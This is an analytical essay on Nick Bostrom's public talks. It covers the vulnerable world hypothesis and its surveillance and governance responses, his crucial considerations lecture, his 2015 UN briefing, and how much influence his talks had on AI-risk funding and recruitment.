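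The last kind of danger discussed on stage comes from billions of people each doing a little damage. Bostrom's example was a climate in which the same emissions caused 15 or 20 degrees of warming by 2100 instead of 3 to 4.5. Anderson thought that humanity would have "got off its ass" and acted if it had faced such numbers, but Bostrom said he "wouldn't bet on it."

Bostrom admits in a note to the paper that the example has a flaw. Carbon dioxide was about ten times its present level in the Cambrian period, so a climate that sensitive would probably have prevented complex life from developing as it did. He suggests a more realistic case in which industry had needed far more chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. But governments phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol because CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, so this example is also some evidence for Anderson's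 side.

The paper has one more category, accidental devastation, which the interview omitted. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Bostrom considers it lucky that they made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The omission matters because in a pure case of this kind everyone means well and would go ahead even if perfectly coordinated, so neither police nor a world government would help unless somebody found the error.

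Anderson said the argument that disturbed him most was that technology keeps making people more powerful, so that eventually one individual will be able to kill everyone. Bostrom answered that people can also invent ways to control how others use such power. The economist Robin Hanson had questioned the trend when he read the draft. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more harm than they used to. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do, and who considered nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle about equally lethal per dollar. This is a good reason to doubt the steady increase Anderson described, but a weaker reason to doubt Bostrom's hypothesis, since a black ball would be a break from the trend.

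### Stopping the technology

Anderson then went through four possible responses with Bostrom. Bostrom thought a general halt to technological progress was neither feasible nor desirable, and in the paper he says that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Anderson countered that treaties had got the world through the nuclear threat, and asked why it could not also negotiate strict rules for synthetic biology before every school had a DNA printer. Bostrom fully agreed that this would be desirable. He suggested that perhaps four or five places in the world could make DNA to order from designs sent in by laboratories, which would create points of control in case they were needed. But he also found it plausible that, under current conditions, someone would discover whatever dangerous knowledge there was to find.

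Bostrom and Anderson disagreed less than it seemed. Nuclear treaties work partly because the material is scarce and inspectors know what to look for. Limiting DNA supply to a few companies would create a similar bottleneck. No treaty could create one for a bomb made from sand, and Anderson did not claim that one could.

He also disliked the picture of an urn whose contents are already settled, since he wanted to believe that human decisions determine what comes out. Bostrom defended a weak form of technological determinism. He said that people will eventually draw every ball if they keep inventing, but that what they do with each technology is still up to them. In the paper he adds that the order matters too, and that researchers should slow down dangerous technologies, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speed up protective ones, such as disease monitoring. He concedes that this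 makes no sense if the colour of every ball is a surprise, so he gives the balls textures that hint at their colours.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in the same journal, Ćirković wants to go much further and map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. A good map would help regulators, but it would also help anyone looking for a weapon, and Nielsen worries that merely naming some dangers brings them closer.

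### Why halving the attackers barely helps

The second response is to reduce the number of people who would use a black ball, by persuading them or locking them up. Bostrom estimated that halving their number would cut the risk by only five or ten per cent.

If attackers act independently and, on average, five of them would each cause a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3%. With half as many attackers, the average is 2.5 and the chance is still 91.8%.

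Bostrom derived his figure differently. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks death tolls of one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone are roughly equally likely. These possibilities span about 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers matters only if the number needed to devastate civilisation falls between the old total and the new one, which are 0.3 orders of magnitude apart (the base-10 logarithm of 2). Dividing 0.3 by 3.9 gives about 8%, in the middle of his range.

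Both calculations assume that the danger is severe. If the expected number of catastrophes is only 0.1, the chance of at least one is 9.5%, and halving the number of attackers nearly halves it, to 4.9%. So reducing the number of attackers works badly against a bomb that anyone can make and well against an attack that few people could manage. Bostrom accepts something close to this in the paper, where he recommends closer screening of laboratory staff during the early years of a dangerous biotechnology, when only specialists can use it. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, which matters a great deal if few people could carry out an attack and very little if anyone could.

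### The freedom tag and world government

That left two responses, and Bostrom thought the world would probably need both. One was policing good enough to intercept anyone who started doing the dangerous thing. Everyone would wear a necklace with cameras pointing in all directions, and AI would review the footage. He suggested calling the necklace the "freedom tag" to make it more acceptable. The audience laughed, and Anderson compared the idea to *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

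In the paper the tag also has microphones, and software passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom notes that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He reckons that at $140 per person a year the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. (For 7.7 billion people that is $1.08 trillion, slightly more than 1% at 2019 exchange rates.)

Mediocre surveillance has the same limitation as persuasion, because stopping half of all attacks achieves no more than halving the number of attackers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would have been more than 7,700 people in 2019. If each made one attempt and any of them could devastate civilisation alone, the police would have to miss fewer than about one attempt in 770,000 to keep the total risk below 1%. A government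 that built only half of this surveillance system would take on most of its dangers and gain very little protection.

Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining within days how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. States would therefore need the system in place beforehand, perhaps on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody activates the system. As a safeguard, he proposes requiring several independent parties to agree before it could operate.

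The other response was global governance strong enough to prevent great-power wars, arms races and the worst damage to shared resources. Anderson offered a historical argument for it, saying that people have centralised force whenever smaller groups became too dangerous. Bostrom agreed that political units had grown, from hunter-gatherer bands to nations and international organisations. He then interrupted to stress that both surveillance and global governance carried "massive risks".

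### Did he recommend it?

Press coverage of this differed. The Next Web (2019) called the four responses "terrifying" the day before the interview, but said that Bostrom was not endorsing his hypothesis as correct. Futurism left out the condition and reported him as arguing that mass government surveillance "will be necessary". TED's own notes on the session, *Possibility* (2019), described such surveillance as "potentially palatable if done right", which is more favourable than anything he said on stage.

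Scholars have had the same dispute. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, treat the paper as the most dramatic sign of where embracing security thinking uncritically may lead. They fear that a global elite would decide what threatens "humanity" and serve its own interests in humanity's name. Ćirković thinks this misunderstands Bostrom, because his measures grow only in proportion to the threat. A commenter under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, likewise argues that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single attacker could start a pandemic that kills billions.

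Bostrom didn't recommend building the system now, as his defenders rightly say, but he does write that protection against black balls is "a considerable reason in favor" of comprehensive surveillance and global governance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true, but he gives no probability. He also compares a state that refuses to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates, though only in a world where that pandemic weapon exists. He says in advance that he will cover "almost nothing" of the downsides because people already know them. Hanson thought this was a mistake, since anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers.

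One such danger, Ćirković proposes, is that surveillance might enlarge the group it is meant to stop, because oppression turns some of its victims into people who want to see the world destroyed. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The character makes the mechanism easy to imagine but is not evidence of how large the effect would be.

Permanence is a more serious problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that AI surveillance could catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but warns that a global government with no rivals could use AI to entrench itself and last for an extremely long time. Bostrom concedes that a captured world government might mean "game over for political progress". Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people but might never recover from a tyranny that nobody could overthrow,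 so only the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by the definition he gave in 2013. Anyone who cares most about the very long run, as he did then, should risk such a government only to stop a black ball that threatens much more than his 15%.

In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), Bostrom and van der Merwe retold the argument for *Aeon* magazine. They explained that effective global governance could come from a world government, a dominant power or very robust cooperation between states, and did not favour any of these. They suggested that leaders start with partial measures: more money and verification powers for the Biological Weapons Convention, licences for do-it-yourself genetic engineering, and DNA synthesis confined to a few closely monitored providers, much as Bostrom had proposed on stage. They thought these measures might protect only temporarily, and only against some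 black balls.

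## Lectures to donors and governments, and what the talks changed

Besides his TED talks, which anyone could watch, Bostrom lectured to small audiences of donors or policymakers, including effective altruists in Oxford in 2014 and diplomats in New York in 2015.

### Crucial considerations, 2014

Bostrom gave "Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy" on 9 July 2014 and warned his listeners that it was a work in progress. He asked them to picture a hiker working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and the calculation about water hardly matters.

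Bostrom called this kind of discovery a crucial consideration, an idea that would, if taken into account, overturn one's conclusions about where to direct one's efforts. He also gave a narrower definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce. For them, a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of a large intermediate goal, such as developing a technology sooner.

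Bostrom used the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations in which one may point the opposite way from the one before it. One of his examples was whether to put more money into nanotechnology, and he took several of the steps from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

| Step | Consideration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it |
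| 2 | It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction. | Don't fund it |
| 3 | Someone will develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first. | Fund it |
| 4 | Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. | Don't fund it |
| 5 | Nobody will prepare seriously until a big project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, which gives more time to prepare. | Fund it as hard as possible |
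| 6 | Superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so superintelligence should come first. | Oppose funding |
| 7 | Opposing it would antagonise scientists whose cooperation matters more. | Don't oppose funding |

Bostrom saw no reason to think this was the last step. He worked through a similar argument about whether to vote and gave up after ten steps, when the reason for staying home had become that the explanation might impress one's friends.

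Some arithmetic makes the sixth step clearer. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology carries 10%, and a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. But the order might also change the risks themselves. If the delay gave researchers time to halve the risk from superintelligence, the total would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, and developing nanotechnology first would again be safer.

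Bostrom gave no numbers of this kind, so each argument in his ladder overrides the earlier ones simply because it is the latest. It should do so only if it outweighs their balance. Someone who accepts the sixth step and thinks the danger is grave need not change course just because some scientists would be annoyed.

Bostrom thought that people with ordinary goals rarely run into such ladders, because billions of people have already tried to have a family and a career, and others can learn from the results. Most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in the billions of years ahead, and nobody has any experience of steering a civilisation for that long.

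Bostrom borrowed an idea from chess programs. A program can't calculate to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position by simple features, such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. For utilitarians he suggested a similar shortcut called "maxipok", which is to choose whatever maximises the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. As in his 2013 paper, he called this only a rule of thumb, and he added that it could go wrong if some futures were much worse than extinction.

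He then guessed which developments would help. He wanted faster progress on the control problem, more international cooperation, and slower progress in computer hardware, nanotechnology and AI itself. He also wanted the leading AI developer to be many years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down at the end and take more care. He couldn't tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad, but the growth of effective altruism looked "robustly good" to him.

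These guesses cover which direction is better but not how much difference anyone could make. Bostrom deliberately set that question aside, but a donor has to consider it. Bostrom's own example was a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who saves everyone time by creating a mailing list. He said this might well make the world worse in expectation, because it might speed up AI. As with the shopper who might crash into a peace envoy, the effect is too small and uncertain to be a good reason not to create the list.

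Bostrom had no "crisp answer" for people who suspect that they have missed a crucial consideration. He suggested doing a little of each of the following:

- Avoid hasty action, especially if it is irreversible.
- Pay for more analysis to find the missing considerations.
- Assume that a new argument changes the expected value of a plan by less than it first seems to.
- Allow for being wrong about ethics. Bostrom imagined a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and they bargain over what to do.
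- Give more weight to nearer and more convenient goals, at least until the larger argument settles down.
- Build up civilisation's capacity to think wisely about such questions.

The third suggestion partly repairs the ladder, since it stops the latest argument from winning automatically. Bostrom also suggested more analysis, which he told the audience his own institute supplied. More analysis helps only if the arguments eventually converge. If each verdict is no more likely to be right than the last, a donor gains nothing by paying for another step. The advice about irreversible action is better because it works even if nobody reaches the top of the ladder, although waiting can also be irreversible when somebody else is building the technology. The suggestion about convenient goals is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's 2013 paper, in which he feared that researchers would neglect the largest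 dangers for more convenient ones.

The lecture influenced its small audience and the institute. Pablo Stafforini transcribed it because he found it so valuable. The institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), lists crucial considerations among the concepts FHI helped make commonplace and cites this lecture for the idea. In 2016 FHI rewrote its mission statement to say it aimed to shed light on "crucial considerations for humanity's future".

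### A briefing at the United Nations, 2015

On 7 October 2015 Bostrom spoke at UN headquarters in New York with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute. Georgia's mission to the UN held the meeting jointly with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). According to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), 130 people from more than 65 countries attended.

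Georgia had become the first country to adopt a national plan against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers with UNICRI's help, and it wanted to share its experience with others. AI was not the main subject. *AI safety at the United Nations* (Tegmark, 2015), a short note accompanying the video, lists Tegmark's talk as starting almost two hours into the recording and Bostrom's twenty minutes after that.

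Bostrom repeated an argument from his 2013 paper that the gravest dangers of this century come from people and their future technologies, not from nature. "All the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category," he told the delegates, as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015).

The organisers at UNICRI had a more immediate worry, that terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver chemical or radioactive material. Bostrom's best-known concern was instead a machine that nobody controls. The two dangers call for different policies, because keeping drones away from terrorists would do nothing to solve the control problem.

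Later descriptions made the event sound grander. In 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute accurately said that Bostrom and Tegmark had led a briefing for UN delegates. In the institute's final report, Sandberg wrote that Bostrom was invited "to address the UN 70th General Assembly", but the briefing was a side event held during the Assembly's seventieth session. UNICRI had used similar wording by November 2016, when its adviser Irakli Beridze put the briefing under the heading "At the General Assembly" in his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016).

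According to those slides, UNICRI next held a session at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague on 30 November 2015, and trained journalists to report on AI and robotics in March 2016. In October 2016 it held another event on emerging technology at the UN, this time with a speaker from a private company. By November 2016 it was also presenting a new Centre on AI and Robotics in The Hague.

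Bostrom and Tegmark deserve at most part of the credit for this. UNICRI launched its AI and robotics programme in 2015 and already called it "new" in its account of the October meeting, so the programme was probably one reason for inviting them. Beridze included a slide headed "An Existential Risk?", but most of his examples were much more immediate, such as a drone carrying radioactive material that landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. He also described how AI might track disease or help small farmers find markets. The briefing may have helped UNICRI interest diplomats, but the institute continued to work mainly on its own concerns.

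### Talks, press and the book

Oxford tried to document Bostrom's influence for the UK's 2014 research assessment, which asked universities to show that their research had effects outside academia. The university's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* lists eight talks and other public presentations since 2008. They include the opening keynote at a *Guardian* conference, a talk to Oxford's benefactors, a keynote at a workshop held partly under the US State Department and the Italian intelligence community, and the keynote at a conference Bostrom had organised.

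Oxford gave audience figures for the press coverage but not for any of the lectures. An interview in *The Atlantic* had over half a million reads, and a BBC News article of April 2013 had 1.2 million readers in a day, more than the number of views Bostrom's first TED talk had by April 2024. Oxford had an interest in making the influence look large, because the results of the assessment affected its funding and reputation. If it had impressive numbers for the lectures, it would presumably have used them.

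The best evidence in the submission that speaking to people directly made a difference is Bostrom's private advice to the insurer Amlin in 2010. The company later put £900,000 into joint research with FHI on systemic risk, the danger that many insurers fail together because they rely on the same models. The University of Oxford says his advice had impressed the company. The result is traceable, but the research was about insurance and had little to do with AI.

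By 2015 Bostrom was travelling overseas to speak nearly every month, at venues ranging from Google's headquarters to a presidential commission in Washington, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015). Khatchadourian went with him to the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom assured a hall full of AI researchers that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. A man in the audience objected that people can't even control computer worms, and would have to work with AI, or for it, instead of containing it. Bostrom replied that some people think the problem is hopeless and others think it will solve itself, and that both views conveniently imply that nobody has to make an effort now.

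This reply doesn't address a third kind of sceptic, who thinks the problem is real but too distant to work on. Etzioni, for example, had once given a short response to a talk by Bostrom and agreed that the field would someday have to face these questions. Hearing Bostrom in person evidently didn't change his view that it was too early to do so.

*Superintelligence* had a much more visible effect. It became a *New York Times* best-seller, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Bill Gates recommended it, and Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter in August 2014, warning that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

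In January 2015 Tegmark brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI safety at a private conference in Puerto Rico. The conference produced an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Musk then pledged $10 million for research on AI safety. Bostrom gave his TED talk about superintelligence in March, and TED released the video in late April. The talk can't have caused the book, Musk's endorsement or the conference, because they all came before it.

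Bostrom's speaking may still have mattered at smaller gatherings. He led a session in Puerto Rico, and Tegmark told Khatchadourian that by the time it began, people were ready to listen to each other. Sandberg describes an Oxford conference in January 2011 where people read an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was new, gave a presentation there. Bostrom's ideas were therefore reaching AI developers four years before the TED talk.

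A few years before the Puerto Rico meeting, researchers had met at Asilomar in California to discuss similar questions and had mostly been sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Between the two meetings, neural networks trained on large amounts of data made sudden progress in recognising speech and images. That progress would also have made researchers more willing to listen, even without the lectures, so the separate effects of Bostrom's talks and his book are hard to measure.

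Sandberg writes that FHI's funding "increased substantially" after the success of *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, and the European Research Council awarded a €2 million grant. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of effective altruism, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, these two Open Philanthropy grants were more than three times what FHI had received before 2016 from its original Oxford funder, from Amlin and from private donors combined. FHI could not spend a large part of the 2018 grant because its faculty limited and later froze hiring.

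Sandberg worked at FHI and says his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He shows that the money came after the book but doesn't prove that the book brought it in. His chapter on outreach covers newspapers, radio, popular books, a museum exhibition, animations and web comics, but doesn't mention a TED talk. This omission is weak evidence that the talks achieved little, since he was writing about the whole institute, but it suggests that someone who was there throughout did not see them as a turning point. The talks could have helped with the small donations and letters that FHI received from ordinary people around the world, but Sandberg doesn't say what prompted those.

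### What drew people to the field

Surveys measure Bostrom's influence more directly, though none of the published figures separates his talks from his writing. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them working on or interested in problems that affect the very long-term future, including risks from AI. It asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that "Nick Bostrom's works" was among the most important influences on several measures, as were FHI, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and the works of Singer and Yudkowsky.

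Respondents divided credit among 34 influences listed by Open Philanthropy, giving 60 to 70% to organisations and 20 to 30% to books, blog posts and other content. On a measure that also counted direct contact with particular people, such as conversations, those people got 30% and content got about 15%. Bostrom seems to have been unusually influential for an author, but even good writing was a fairly small part of what brought these respondents in.

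Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whom it or its advisers already knew and thought promising, so the sample leaves out nearly everyone who was put off by the arguments. Rose thinks that most of the influences the survey recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, when the book was new and the TED video was already online. Respondents could have encountered Bostrom's ideas through either the book or the video, although Rose attributes the authors' influence to their written work.

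A TED talk can recruit people. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* reports that 43 people in a survey of effective altruists had heard of the movement through Singer's TED talk, which had 1.1 million views on TED's website. That is about one respondent for every 26,000 views. At the same rate, the 4.6 million views of Bostrom's 2015 talk would correspond to roughly 180 people, a substantial number for a small field. But Singer was promoting a movement that viewers could join straight away, while Bostrom described a technical problem that few of them could work on. Bostrom's talk could have recruited a significant number of people, but nobody has published a count.

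AI risk has become much more prominent at the UN since the side event of 2015. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He used "existential" more loosely than Bostrom, whose definition would not normally include inequality. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He raised the subject at the Security Council the next day.

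Nothing connects these speeches to Bostrom's lectures. When Guterres argued in September that governments should act, he cited the growing number of people building AI who were "sounding the alarm".
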